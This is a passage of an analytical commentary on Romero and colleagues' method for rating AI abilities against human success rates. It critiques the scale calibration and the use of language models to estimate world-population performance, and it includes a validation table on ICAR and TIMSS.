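A model with an ability of 4 in both attention and spatial reasoning would look equally good at both on an uncorrected profile, but among people a 4 in attention would be far rarer. Romero and colleagues recalibrate the scales for this reason, and report that current AI then stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. Recalibrating makes sense if the true relation between demand and human success is a straight line on the logarithmic scale. For some scales the line fits poorly, and for understanding other minds it slopes the wrong way, probably because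 there were too few hard questions. The fitted lines also don't pass through zero. The line for spatial reasoning, extended to zero demand, implies that only a few people in a hundred would succeed. That may be an artefact of extending a noisy line, but it doesn't support a true zero in the ratings.

### Estimating how untested people would do

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate the results. In one case, they gave the model a PISA question about the length of a man's steps and told it that 19% of the 15-year-olds who took it answered correctly. The model then had to estimate what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other differences.

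They checked the method on tests where the success rate of all test-takers was known. A language model received the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and estimated the rate for all test-takers. The table compares the five language models with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the overall rate equals the subgroup's.

| Test | Average error of the language models | Average error of the simple method | Correlation, language models | Correlation, simple method |
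|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

The language models roughly halved the error on ICAR. On TIMSS, most did worse than the simple method, and all ranked the questions less accurately. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the method works for populations close to the models' training data and fails in a predictable way elsewhere. They may be right, but the method would then fail for most of the world's population.

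The world estimate is also harder than the check, in which the subgroup was part of the whole group and everyone had sat the same test. The model has to extrapolate from schoolchildren or volunteers to infants, people who cannot read and people with dementia. There is no known answer to compare with, and one result suggests that the models' estimates differ widely. On 57 TIMSS cases in the calibration stage, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the reference rates by 9 points on average, and those of the other four models by 43 to 45 points. If all five were compared with the same rates, DeepSeek's estimates must have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average.

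Small errors in the estimated share of people who succeed matter most for hard tasks. An estimate three percentage points too high barely changes the level if the true share is 50%, but lowers it from 2 to 1.4 if the true share is 1%. At level 4, where 1 person in 10,000 succeeds, even a survey of 20,000 people would find only about two who could do the task. School tests contain few questions near that hard.

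The world's population can still serve as a reference. Romero and colleagues compare this to defining a unit of length by the average human foot. The choice of foot matters little once everyone uses the same scale, and we can then place students, specialists or machines on it. They also warn that including babies in the reference group makes "human level" easier to reach. The scale must first be calibrated accurately, which probably requires testing a broad sample of people, at least on the easier levels. Language models could then help to fill in gaps between groups whose results are known.

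Even with perfect data, the scale would not distinguish among tasks that nobody can do. With about 8 billion people alive, a task that only one of them can do is at level 9.9 when B is 10. If nobody can do a task, p is zero and the level is infinite, so the formula gives the same level to a proof that a mathematician narrowly failed to find and to one that no person could ever find. Machines can still be compared on such tasks, but only with a measure that doesn't depend on how many people succeed.
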